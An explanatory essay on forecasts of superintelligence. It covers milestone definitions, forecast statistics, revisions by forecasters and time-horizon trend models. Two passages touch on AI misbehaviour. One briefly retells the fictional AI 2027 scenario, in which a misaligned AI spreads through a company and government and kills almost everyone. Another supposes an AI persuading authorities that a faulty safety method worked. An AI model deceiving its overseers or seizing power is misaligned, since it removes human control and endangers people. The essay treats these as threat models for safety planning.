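# Forecasts of superintelligence for 2027 to 2029, and whether the exact date matters for strategy

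## What counts as arrival and what a forecast date says

Superintelligence is AI that far outperforms the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. No one has built it. An AI timeline is a forecast of when someone will, or of when AI will reach some earlier milestone. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted that supercomputers would reach human-level AI by 2010, and he later moved the date to 2040, according to the *AI Futures Model* (2025) from the AI Futures Project, a small research group that specialises in these forecasts. For most of the time since then, the forecast dates were too far off to change anyone's plans. Several now fall within three years, so people who work on making AI safe have to decide whether to start anything that takes longer than that.

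Careful people give widely different dates. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI able to replace a company's AI researchers would probably arrive during 2027. The inventor Ray Kurzweil has predicted since 1999 that AI will reach human-level intelligence by 2029. In early 2026, the philosopher Toby Ord wrote in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* that the midpoint of his forecast was 2038, for AI that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress and could take over the world if its goals conflicted with ours.

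These people disagree by less than the spread from 2027 to 2038 suggests, because they are predicting dates for different events. Wording alone can move a forecast by decades. In a 2023 survey, AI academics gave a median of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for when all human occupations could be fully automated. It makes little sense for the second date to be later, since a machine that outperforms people at every task could presumably do every job.

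### The milestones

The AI Futures Project has mostly stopped using the term "artificial general intelligence" because people mean such different things by it. Ord mentions a February 2026 article in *Nature* arguing that existing AI already qualifies. The project instead forecasts dates for a series of narrower milestones.

The earliest milestone is the Automated Coder, or AC. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) defines it as the point where an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The choice is between AI alone and engineers alone, so an AI that makes engineers five times as productive but still needs them could pass this test if the company preferred it to the engineers.

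The next milestone is the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR). A company with a SAR would rather rely on it alone than employ a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. A SAR has "research taste", which an Automated Coder may lack. This is the skill of choosing directions, picking experiments and learning from the results.

Both of those milestones concern work inside an AI company. Top-Expert-Dominating AI, or TED-AI, equals or beats the leading human specialists in nearly every kind of mental work, including law, medicine and accountancy. The AI Futures Project imagines placing a system in the present day with the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare. The system counts as TED-AI if it could then fully automate 95% of the remote-work jobs in the United States. It need not do all of them at once, since there might not be enough chips, but it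 must be able to do any tenth of them with half of the country's AI hardware.

For superintelligence (ASI) "much better than the best humans" needs a number, and the project's number is two. The gap between the AI and the best human must be twice the gap between the best human and the median professional, again at virtually all cognitive tasks. For a related milestone that covers AI research only, the group writes the rule in standard deviations, the usual unit of spread within a population:

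$$s_{AI} - s_{top} = 2\,(s_{top} - s_{median})$$

If the best researcher is three standard deviations above the median, the AI must be nine above it. No human has ever scored that high, so the definition extends a human scale well beyond the data it was based on, but it is still more useful than "vastly smarter".

Transformative AI is a different kind of milestone, defined by what AI does to the world. An older definition, which Ajeya Cotra used in forecasting, required the growth of the world economy to accelerate tenfold. Ord's looser definition covers AI that could take over if it were misaligned (pursuing goals its developers did not intend), has made half of all people permanently unemployable, or has doubled the pace of technological progress. Ord picks this threshold because plans that mature after it are likely to be badly disrupted. Transformative AI could come after TED-AI, if a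 company kept a TED-AI to itself for a year, or before it, if a weaker system spread widely enough to change the world.

*What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, by the AI safety group Redwood Research, discusses how people could tell whether the AI company Anthropic's prediction of "powerful AI" had come true. The term means roughly a system that exceeds Nobel Prize winners in most fields and runs in millions of copies at many times human speed. Redwood concluded that an AI company's own staff could judge fairly easily whether AI had automated AI research. Automation of other work would be less clear-cut and take longer to establish, and the public might learn late if the company held back its strongest systems. By the same reasoning, the Automated Coder is the easiest milestone to observe, because it is the narrowest and the people who would notice it work with the system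 every day. But the test for it depends on what a company would prefer if forced to make a choice that no company actually faces, so outsiders will mostly have to infer the answer from staff surveys and company disclosures.

### The point of no return

None of these capabilities marks quite the right date for someone trying to reduce the danger from AI. Kokotajlo argued in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* that planners should care about the point of no return, when people lose most of their power to make the outcome safer. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz uses the term in nearly the same way in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), to mean the time after which human decisions can no longer, for practical purposes, change what happens. Both writers expect people to lose influence gradually and treat the single "point" as a convenience.

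The case for planning around the point of no return is that a safety technique is worthless if researchers finish it a month after that point, whatever AI can do by then. A technique finished a month before may be very valuable, even if a superintelligence already exists in a laboratory where people still control it.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a well-known scenario, shows how far apart the two kinds of date can be. In it, a fictional company's AI automates coding in early 2027 and becomes superintelligent within about a year. Eli Lifland, one of the scenario's authors, retold the plot in episode *50* of AXRP (2026), a podcast on AI risk. A committee of officials and company leaders sees signs that the AI is misaligned and votes on whether to slow down. In the darker of two endings, it votes to race on, the AI spreads through the company and the government, and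 in 2030 it kills almost everyone. The last choice at which the story branches comes in 2027, about three years before the catastrophe.

Kokotajlo also argues that economic statistics would give poor warning. Speeding up the world economy takes large quantities of cheap AI, along with new products and factories, and established firms will resist. Gaining decisive political influence might take only one very capable system that costs a million dollars a day to run. An AI produced by a faulty safety method might need even less, because it would only have to help persuade the authorities that the method had worked, which many important people would already believe. He compares this to European conquest. European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans by 1700, but world economic growth picked up only around 1850.

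The parallel is loose, as Kokotajlo admits, and the essay allows that the point of no return might instead come years after growth accelerates. A bigger problem for forecasting is that nobody has a test for the point of no return. People might pass it without noticing and argue about it afterwards. So forecasters date capabilities, which they can at least define, and a planner who uses their dates has to guess when, relative to TED-AI, human choices stop mattering.

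### Mode, median and interval

Two people who agree on the milestone can still quote different years from the same forecast, because a serious forecast spreads probability over many years and there are several ways to reduce that spread to a single year.

Ord works through the example of Kokotajlo's early 2026 forecast for TED-AI. The most likely single year, or mode, was 2028. The median, the date by which the chance reaches 50%, was 2030. The 80% interval, which leaves out the earliest and latest tenths of the probability, ran from 2027 to some time after 2050.

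The most likely year comes before the midpoint because the curve is skewed to the right. TED-AI could not arrive before the forecast began, so the early side is short and steep, while the late side trails off for decades. Few years have passed by the peak, so the total probability up to that point is still low. Kokotajlo gave TED-AI only a 27% chance of arriving by 2028, so on this forecast the most likely year would probably pass without it.

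Ord also divides the curve by American presidential terms:

| When TED-AI arrives | Probability |
|---|---|
| Current term (to January 2029) | 28% |
| Next term (to January 2033) | 35% |
| The term after that (to January 2037) | 13% |
| Later | 24% |

A journalist could take three accurate headlines from this curve. "Expert's most likely date is 2028" reports the peak. "Expert expects it by 2030" reports the median, but only if readers take "expects" to mean even odds, and most will not. Ord prefers something close to a third headline, "Nobody knows". In his view, a sensible policymaker who understood the curve would conclude that TED-AI might come any time from next year to six presidential terms from now, with a one-in-five chance that it falls outside that range.

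Ord concedes that "no idea" undersells the forecast, and it does so considerably. Kokotajlo put 63% on TED-AI before January 2033. Even with such a wide interval, someone who planned to start preparing in 2033 would be ignoring a strong claim. But the interval is too wide to treat 2030 as a deadline, or as assurance that nothing will happen in 2027.

The average of the distribution is later still. It would fall near the end of 2031 even if every outcome came at the earliest date the figures allow. Its true value depends on how far the tail extends beyond 2050, and nobody has much evidence about that. This is one reason forecasters quote medians.

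The table also shows how a median can move later even if the original forecast was not mistaken. Suppose TED-AI has not arrived by January 2029 and the forecaster has learned nothing else. The 28% probability assigned to earlier dates no longer applies, so the new median is the date that splits the remaining 72% in half. That is when the original cumulative probability reached 64% (28% + 36%), in about January 2033. The old median was the end of 2030, so it has moved about two years later only because time has passed. In practice, those years would also bring other evidence, which could move the date either way.

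Kokotajlo has since replaced this forecast. By April 2026 the median for the Automated Coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and in November the members of the AI Futures Project gave probabilities between 35% and 65% for TED-AI before 2028. Nearly all such forecasts are lopsided, including Ord's, whose 80% interval runs from 3 years to 100.

Some predictions give a date but no probabilities. Anthropic wrote in March 2025 that it expected powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research read some of the company's statements as implying a probability above 50% and others as implying a substantial chance, perhaps above 25%. It settled on about 50% as a working guess. Without a probability, nobody can say how badly the forecaster did if the date passes without the predicted AI.

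### Dates that assume nobody slows down

A forecast may also carry a condition. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) announced that from August 2026 their dates would assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Before then, their supporting material implied that they allowed for slowdowns with non-technical causes, such as government intervention, but some of them were assuming none. This matters when comparing the group's dates from before and after that August. Their November forecast carries a similar condition, that there is no substantial deliberate slowdown.

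A date of this kind describes what AI companies could do if nobody held them back. To turn it into a prediction of what will happen, one has to add the chance and the length of any delay. Let $T_0$ be the arrival date with no slowdown and $D$ the delay. If the two are independent, the probability of arrival by time $t$ is

$$P(T \le t) = \sum_d P(D = d)\; P(T_0 \le t - d)$$

A hypothetical forecaster gives a 40% chance of arrival by the end of 2027 and a 60% chance by the end of 2028 if nobody slows down. The forecaster also sees a 20% chance of a one-year delay. The chance of arrival by the end of 2028 is then 0.8 × 60% plus 0.2 × 40%, or 56%.

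In December 2026, Oscar did this calculation with real forecasts in *Expert forecasters estimate a 19% chance of deliberate pacing delaying TED-AI*. A panel from the Swift Centre, a forecasting organisation, had estimated how long pacing of any kind, meaning any deliberate limit on how fast the most advanced AI improves, might delay TED-AI. The panel's pooled estimate implied a median delay of about four months and a mean of about eight. The mean is higher because a small chance of a long delay pulls it up. When Oscar added these delays to the AI Futures Project's November forecasts, the median dates for TED-AI became seven to nine months later.

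That result assumes that pacing is equally likely whether AI is near or far, which Oscar doubts. Later arrival gives governments more time to pass laws, while earlier arrival is more alarming and might provoke a reaction. Oscar expects the first effect to be stronger. If so, the later part of the curve should move back more than the early part. The condition is also slightly unclear, because some of the panel thought that voluntary safety measures might already have caused a month's delay.

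Which date someone needs depends on the decision. A government considering whether to slow AI down needs the conditional date, because it has to know what happens if it does nothing. A student deciding whether to begin a five-year doctorate needs the date that includes likely delays. If governments halt development in 2027 and there is no SAR by the end of that year, that will not show that the conditional forecast was wrong.

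### How readers misread the title *AI 2027*

The year in that title was the one the authors thought most likely when they published, but their medians were somewhat later, as they explained in a note added in November 2025. Many news outlets reported the year as a firm prediction. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) gives the April 2025 medians for TED-AI as 2028 for Kokotajlo and 2031 for Lifland.

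Lifland told AXRP that the scenario's 2027 timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing in early 2024. The median had moved later by the time they published, but they kept 2027 because moving the story to 2028 or 2029 would have required a lot of rewriting, and everyone on the team still thought 2027 was one of the most likely years. When the interviewer asked why they expected superhuman AI in 2027, Lifland first asked which milestone the question was about.

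The mix-up also distorted later coverage. When the group published longer forecasts at the end of 2025, newspapers including the *Guardian* and the *Independent* compared the old most likely year with a new figure of a different kind, and attributed to Kokotajlo a default projection based on Lifland's assumptions. Kokotajlo's most likely year for TED-AI had moved from 2027 to 2028, and his median from 2028 to December 2030. Comparing the old most likely year with the new median makes the forecast appear to have slipped by almost four years.

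## Who predicts what, and how the predictions have moved

Several prominent forecasters moved their dates towards 2027 in the first three weeks of November 2026. The main cause was a report by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, which estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate. Lifland and colleagues responded on 10 November by forecasting a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. Three days later, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel predicted in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026) that AI would be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and plausibly by 2027. Earlier in the year he would probably have said superintelligence was most of a decade away. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, told Patel in *Paul Christiano* (2026)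 that there was maybe a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if development does not slow. He was speaking as a private citizen.

Other people who read the same report were more cautious. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028, assuming nobody slows development. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026), the writer Karthik Tadepalli argues that people are changing their minds too quickly. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind who has long predicted later dates, discussed the question with Kokotajlo in Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026). Erdil gave a 10–20% chance over the next three years to a "software-only singularity", in which AI, using a fixed stock of chips, improves AI research so much that ten years of progress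 might take six months.

| Forecaster | Milestone | Date or probability | Stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | SAR | Likely in 2027, if no substantial deliberate slowdown | November 2026 |
| Lifland and colleagues | TED-AI | 35–65% before 2028, same condition | November 2026 |
| Christiano, speaking to Patel | Superintelligence | About 1 in 3 within a year, if no slowing | November 2026 |
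| Mowshowitz | SAR | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 | November 2026 |
| Patel | AI equal to the best experts in every field | By 2030, plausibly 2027 | November 2026 |
| Tadepalli | Superintelligence | Unlikely in 2027 | November 2026 |
| Erdil, speaking to Patel | Full automation | Median 2040 | November 2026 |
| Ord, for Forethought | Transformative AI | Median 2038 | Early 2026 |
| Metaculus users, in Forethought | AGI | About five years away | Cited early 2026 |
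| Dario Amodei of Anthropic, in Forethought | AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things | Most likely 2026–27 | January 2025 |
| Heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, in Kokotajlo and colleagues | AGI | Within five years | By April 2025 |
| AI academics | Machines that outperform humans at every task | Median 2047 | 2023 |

The older rows predate METR's report, and some of those forecasters would probably give earlier dates today.

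The forecasts in the November rows agree partly because they share a source, METR's report. Lifland and colleagues call it their biggest single piece of evidence, Patel's essay cites it first, and Mowshowitz treats Christiano's predictions as a reaction to it. Forecasters also influence each other. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) was already moving to earlier dates, and wrote in *Timelines are getting crazy short* that the Christiano interview, published the day before, had pushed him further in that direction. If METR's estimate is too high, most of these forecasts are too early for the same reason, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among people who had worked separately.

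The disagreement is also smaller than it looks from the medians. Kokotajlo puts the probability of AI that is more competent than any human expert before 2029 at more than 50%, and Erdil puts it at about 20%. The two agreed that the difference was not huge and that even Erdil's figure was high enough to require a serious plan, although Patel had expected them to debate.

### Where the dates come from

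Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed thousands of researchers who had presented work at the main AI conferences. Each respondent either gave probabilities for a few set years or gave years for a few set probabilities. The organisers fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. According to Ord's essay for Forethought, the averaged dates moved about 30% closer between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, but individual answers varied so widely that the 80% intervals ran from years to centuries. The answers also depended heavily on the question's wording, with different versions producing dates of 2047 and 2116. The respondents' conference work is evidence that they can do AI research, which is a different skill from predicting where the field will be in twenty years.

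Expert panels ask the same people repeatedly about things that will be settled soon, then score their answers. LEAP, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares the forecasts of AI experts with those of the public and of superforecasters, people who have done unusually well at predicting geopolitical events. Forecasters do well on most geopolitical questions by assuming that things will go on much as before, but that habit leads to large errors in a field where the quantities of interest double several times a year. Panel members also have many questions to get through. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), panel member Benjamin Todd describes his own LEAP entries as rushed.

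On Metaculus, a prediction website, anyone can enter a forecast on a question with written rules, and the site publishes a combined estimate. The site's estimated wait for AGI fell from about 50 years to about 5 within five years. Each question's rules define the milestone, and they may set a lower bar than the reader has in mind. According to the AI Futures Project, Lifland entered a median of 2041 for "weakly general AI" in 2020 and probably thought real AGI would come later. Users also choose which questions to answer, so people already excited or worried about AI are more likely to answer the ones about AI. Lifland used to correct for this by assuming that people interested in AI leaned towards early dates, and in 2021 he kept his own median at about 2060. He has since moved it more than 25 years earlier.

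Prices in real-money prediction markets are also less informative for the 2030s than for this year and next. A trader gains little from tying up money for ten years in a contract on AI in 2036, and the winnings may be worth little if AI has upended the economy by then.

Statements from inside AI companies are the hardest to weigh. Such claims help company heads raise money and recruit staff, and people who expect AGI soon are more likely to join an AI company. But employees also see models months before anyone else. Kokotajlo's median forecast fell from 2029 to 2027 after he joined OpenAI in 2022, then remained at 2027 for two years.

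Kokotajlo and colleagues give some weight to insiders' predictions. They argue that if nobody at the AI companies expected an Automated Coder by 2029, that would be a good reason to think it will not arrive by then, so the fact that some researchers there do expect it must be at least slight evidence that it will. Redwood Research was much more sceptical of Anthropic's prediction of powerful AI by early 2027, giving it a probability of around 6%. That prediction now has only a few months left to come true. Amodei made a similar statement in January 2025 with a deadline of the end of 2027, which has roughly even odds of coming true on the AI Futures Project's current numbers.

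### One group's dates since April 2025

The AI Futures Project has published its changes of mind in more detail than anyone else. Its dates start from a quantitative model, and each forecaster then adjusts them, a step that *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) labels "intuition". The adjustments are large. In April 2025, two versions of the model gave medians of 2027 and 2028 for a superhuman coder, a slightly more demanding milestone than the Automated Coder. Lifland gave 2030, because the model might be wrong or missing something, and then added a year for TED-AI. In January 2026, he put the Automated Coder a year and a half later than the newer model did, but TED-AI a year and a half earlier.

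| Stated | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | TED-AI | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | TED-AI | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | TED-AI | 2030 | 2035 |
| December 2025–January 2026 | TED-AI | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| December 2025–January 2026 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
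| April 2026 | TED-AI | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |
| November 2026 | SAR | 2027 | 2027 |

(The April figures for TED-AI apply the group's statement that those medians moved "about 1.5 years sooner".)

Both forecasters moved their predictions later throughout 2025. Kokotajlo did so because he thought events were running behind the *AI 2027* scenario. Lifland did so after finding errors in the group's model and seeing evidence that AI tools were slowing some programmers down, and he revised his forecast again after early results from the new model. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) also lowered its estimate of the chance of fully automated AI research before 2028. The author acknowledged that the year's steady progress might make automation by 2033 more likely, but did not think this outweighed the absence of the unusually fast progress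 that had seemed possible.

In April 2026 Kokotajlo and Lifland both moved their forecasts earlier, mainly because AI agents had improved at coding faster than they had expected. In August they moved their dates only slightly earlier, and Kokotajlo gave even odds of a SAR before 2029. Less than three months later, every member of the group thought a SAR would probably arrive during 2027. Kokotajlo's median had therefore moved from about the end of 2028 to some time in 2027. Lifland's change was larger, because in April he had expected even the Automated Coder, an easier milestone, in mid-2030.

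These changes look small compared with the earlier ones. In 2018, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was about 2070, and by early 2020 it was about 2050. By November 2020, he gave even odds that the point of no return would come by 2030.

### How well earlier forecasts did

In October 2026, Todd compared eighteen months of AI progress with what various groups had predicted. Almost everyone had expected it to be slower.

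| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard maths problems | Todd: 32% by end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% by end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most panellists: 3 hours by end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
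| Share of work tasks done with AI help | Most panellists: 4% by end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves an open maths problem such as a Millennium Prize problem | AI researchers: median of about 2054 | September 2026 |

The forecast in the last row, from a December 2024 survey of more than a thousand AI researchers, was wrong by 28 years. Todd did little better, with a 7% chance by the end of 2027. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts somewhat less. Only company leaders were mostly too optimistic, and not by much. Todd thinks anyone who took what company leaders said would happen in six months, and expected it in six to eighteen months instead, would have done well.

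One exception was Todd's forecast of $225 billion of revenue by the end of 2026, which now looks too high. Another was that most forecasters, including Todd, correctly said AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment.

*AI 2027* made dozens of predictions within a single scenario. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared each predicted quantity with what had happened and calculated how fast events were moving relative to the scenario, with 100% meaning exactly on schedule. Their estimate in February 2026 was about 65%. At that pace, the scenario's progression from automated coding to superintelligence, which takes up 2027 in the original, would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Grouping the predictions by category gave 58–66%, while treating each prediction separately gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. They preferred the lower numbers.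 By July, more data had raised their estimate to about 75%, and in August they gave a range of 70–90%.

When the story came out, one co-author called it "an 80th percentile fast scenario" in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, so a grade below 100% does not mean that the authors expected progress to be too fast.

The newsletter Second Thoughts raised a better objection, that AI's contribution to the speed of research was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted by that point. The 65% grade mostly reflected benchmark scores and data-centre construction, so the scenario could get a respectable average while missing the AI-driven research speedup on which the whole story depends. A member of the AI Futures Project replied that revenue, which was at 80% of prediction in the February grading, had since exceeded the prediction. This is a fair point about usefulness, but revenue is weak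 evidence of research speed. The objection looked strong until November, when Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's report that AI-driven acceleration was five months ahead of the scenario. If METR is right, the prediction that had looked least accurate nine months earlier is now among the most accurate.

The people with the earliest dates have earned a little trust about superintelligence, but the misses in Todd's table are less independent than they look. Todd traces many of his own to a single uncertainty in early 2025. AI progress had sped up in 2024, nobody knew whether it would stay fast, and his forecasts often landed halfway between the old trend and the new one. The new trend continued, so his forecasts on several different tests were too low for the same reason, which makes six such misses closer to one piece of evidence than to six.

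A record like this also cannot show whether forecasters had insight or just a habit of guessing early or late. When nearly everything arrives sooner than expected, people who habitually guess early will score well even if their reasons were bad. If the 2024 trend had faded, the same scoring would have made the sceptics look insightful.

Nobody has a series of past data points for TED-AI. Forecasters can predict next year's FrontierMath score by extending the trend in past scores, but TED-AI covers nearly every kind of remote job, and most of that work has no benchmark. Forecasters were wrong about the tests and right about GDP and employment in the same period, so progress on the tests can evidently be much faster than change elsewhere. Tadepalli similarly notes that METR's findings concern the automation of AI research and don't establish whether a SAR would lead quickly to TED-AI.

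The record is strong evidence against the common habit of dismissing near-term forecasts on the grounds that AI is always overhyped. The half of forecasters who expected faster progress has been more accurate about measurable abilities a year or two ahead. This record is more relevant to the forecast of a SAR in 2027 than to any date for TED-AI or superintelligence, because 2027 is about a year away and a SAR concerns AI research, where some measurements now exist.

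### Whether forecasters chase the news

Kokotajlo moved his median date for TED-AI almost three years later during 2025, then reversed most of that change in 2026. To a sceptic, this looks like following the headlines. The group answers that METR's estimate was very surprising, and that a big surprise should move a forecast a long way. In August, even the group's most aggressive model, run with Kokotajlo's settings, gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7x or more in November. The group derives the 1.7x figure from METR's report.

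The arithmetic supports this answer, but only if the report is reliable. Take a hypothetical forecaster who in August put 80% on a slow account of AI progress, which gave such a report a 4% chance of appearing, and 20% on a fast account, which gave it 40%. Bayes' rule multiplies the old odds by the ratio of those two chances:

$$\frac{P(\text{fast}\mid\text{report})}{P(\text{slow}\mid\text{report})}=\frac{0.20}{0.80}\times\frac{0.40}{0.04}=2.5$$

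The forecaster should now put 71% on the fast account. Moving there from 20% in one month would be correct, even though it would look like panic from outside. But reports can be mistaken, and METR would not have been surprised by a true overall acceleration anywhere from 1.3x to 3x. If a report like this had a 20% chance of appearing even in the slow world, the odds for the fast account would be only 0.5, and its probability would rise from 20% to 33%. Most of the argument about whether people overreacted in November is about how likely such a report was in the slow world.

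A forecaster who uses all the available evidence should not be able to guess which way the next revision will go. Kokotajlo's median moved later four times in a row between February 2025 and January 2026, and his dates then moved earlier three times in a row. Some of the first run was automatic, because the median drifts later as time passes without TED-AI. Even so, runs like these are more typical of someone who revises too little each time than of someone who overreacts to news. But the series is short, and the reversal suggests that at least some of the 2025 revisions were a response to noise.

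Mowshowitz interprets November in much the same way. Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing their faster internal pace for months, and he thinks people who waited for METR to confirm it should have updated earlier. He also thinks some of them have now gone too far by treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome.

Tadepalli's own view has moved both ways. He first wrote an explainer that largely confirmed METR's findings, then became less comfortable with it after more thought and new evidence. He calls other people's revisions "suspiciously asymmetric". As evidence for later dates, he cites Google DeepMind, which many people, including him, had stopped counting as a leading laboratory. Its newest Gemini models compete with the best public ones, though its reported research automation looks closer to OpenAI's than to METR's picture of Anthropic. If AI-driven research were already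 deciding who leads, DeepMind should have found it harder to catch up. This is weaker evidence than three months of access to Anthropic, since DeepMind may still be behind on unreleased models, but people should have moved their dates at least slightly later because of it.

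## Dates from trends in what AI systems can do

Most forecasts of automated coding begin with a line on a graph. The forecaster picks a quantity that rises as AI improves, fits a curve to its past values, decides what value it will have when the milestone arrives, and reads off the date. If the quantity doubles at a steady rate, the calculation is

$$t^{*} = t_0 + T\,\log_2\frac{x^{*}}{x_0}$$

where $x_0$ is the value at the starting date $t_0$, $T$ is the doubling time and $x^{*}$ is the value that counts as arrival.

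Because the formula uses a logarithm, a factor-of-two error in the starting value or the arrival value shifts the forecast by only one doubling time, usually a few months. An error in the doubling time matters more because it lengthens or shortens the whole wait proportionally. The formula also works only if the doubling time stays constant and the quantity stays connected to the milestone, and neither is safe to assume. Forecasters have used this method to estimate when the Automated Coder will arrive, based on the length of task that AI can complete, the speed-up that engineers get from AI, and the revenue of AI companies.

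### Time horizons

An AI's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs. METR has published these figures since March 2025. Its tasks are software work, such as writing a function or training a classifier, and a program scores each result. To find a task's length, METR has software engineers attempt it, typically about four times, and averages the times of the successful attempts. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, note that 29% of the 228 tasks have no valid human timing, sometimes because too few people succeeded, and that METR uses an expert's estimate for those.

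Each AI then attempts the tasks repeatedly. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the next step, which is to fit a logistic curve for each AI relating its chance of success $p$ to the task's length $t$:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha - \beta\log_2 t$$

The chance is 50% when the right-hand side is zero, so the 50% horizon is $2^{\alpha/\beta}$. Forecasters also use an 80% horizon, which is much shorter. For GPT-5, released in August 2025, the 50% horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes and the 80% horizon was 25 minutes, according to tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*.

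METR's first paper found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, rising from two seconds for GPT-2 to 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025. According to a review of that paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, if the trend continued, AI would complete month-long tasks half the time between 2027 and 2031. Later estimates of the doubling time are shorter. Redwood Research put it at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. *METR Time Horizons* put it at about three and a half months for the most recent models, which is tenfold growth a year.

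Neither the doubling time nor the horizon an AI would need to count as an Automated Coder is settled. For the *AI 2027* forecast, Lifland chose a horizon of 10 years and a co-forecaster, Nikola Jurkovic, chose six weeks. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog offered one rationale for 10 years, which is that someone who spends a quarter of a 40-year career writing software never does a software task longer than that. The same reader thought an AI that reliably did a month's work in 20 minutes would already be superhuman.

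The table applies the formula, using 2,000 working hours per year, to Claude Opus 4.6, which had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026.

| Horizon that counts as arrival | Doubling every 3.5 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| Six weeks (250 hours) | May 2027 | August 2028 |
| 10 years (20,000 hours) | March 2029 | May 2032 |

Lifland and Jurkovic set their thresholds for the 80% horizon, so by their measure these dates would be later. The dates span five years even though they all use the same data and assume steady growth. Lifland and colleagues acknowledged in August 2026 that it was unclear whether any finite horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder. An AI might finish very large self-contained projects and still be so bad at interpreting vague requests that no company would replace its engineers with it.

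### The model behind *AI 2027*

AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* estimated when a superhuman coder would arrive, meaning an AI that can do any coding task an AI company's best engineer does, much faster and more cheaply. One of its two methods, "time-horizon extension", started from the length of task that AI could complete with 80% reliability, which was 15 minutes in early 2025. It projected when this horizon would reach the length each forecaster chose as the bar for a superhuman coder, added a few months for the AI to become cheap, and then shortened the wait to account for AI's help with research. The forecasters gave about 40% probability to the horizon doubling at a steady rate and about 40% to each doubling taking 10% less time than the one before.

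The preferred method in *Superhuman coding in AI 2027* was "benchmarks-and-gaps". It started from the predicted date when AI would match the best humans on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning engineering tasks, and estimated how much longer AI would need to handle month-long coding projects. It then added a direct guess for each remaining obstacle, such as handling larger and more complicated software. In one version, getting to month-long projects took about 18 months and the guessed gaps took more than 24. With so much guesswork, the results depended heavily on the forecaster. The median was 2027 for Jurkovic, 2028 for Lifland and 2032 for a team at the forecasting company FutureSearch.

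The most thorough criticism came from a computational physicist who writes as titotal and who read the code as well as the write-up. The main target of titotal, in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), was the faster curve. If the first doubling takes $T_0$ and each one takes a fraction $a$ less than the last, then $n$ doublings take

$$t_n = T_0\,\frac{1-(1-a)^n}{a}$$

However large $n$ becomes, this never exceeds $T_0/a$. In the forecast, the first doubling took 4.5 months and each later one took 10% less time than the one before, so the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, around the end of 2028. That date doesn't depend on the starting horizon or the threshold the forecaster chooses. When a Reddit user lowered the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the most likely date for a superhuman coder was still in 2026.

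The waits below come from those settings, before any allowance for AI speeding up research.

| Horizon that counts as arrival | Steady 4.5-month doubling | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| Six weeks | 45 months | 29 months |
| 10 years | 73 months | 37 months |

Raising the required time horizon 80-fold delays the forecast date by 28 months on the steady curve and by less than eight months on the faster one. A forecaster who believes in the faster curve therefore hardly needs to worry about which horizon to require, because the curve's shape already determines the date to within a year.

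Past data are not enough to determine which shape is right. titotal fitted two different faster-than-exponential curves, each with three adjustable numbers, to METR's 11 data points, and both fit about equally well. One gave an infinite horizon by 2030 and the other a horizon of a few months. Another year of data has not helped much. The 80% horizon rose from 15 minutes in February 2025 to three hours in April 2026. The steady curve would have predicted 2.2 hours and the faster one 2.9. The result is closer to the faster curve's prediction, but steady doubling every four months fits just as well, and METR changed its tasks in between.

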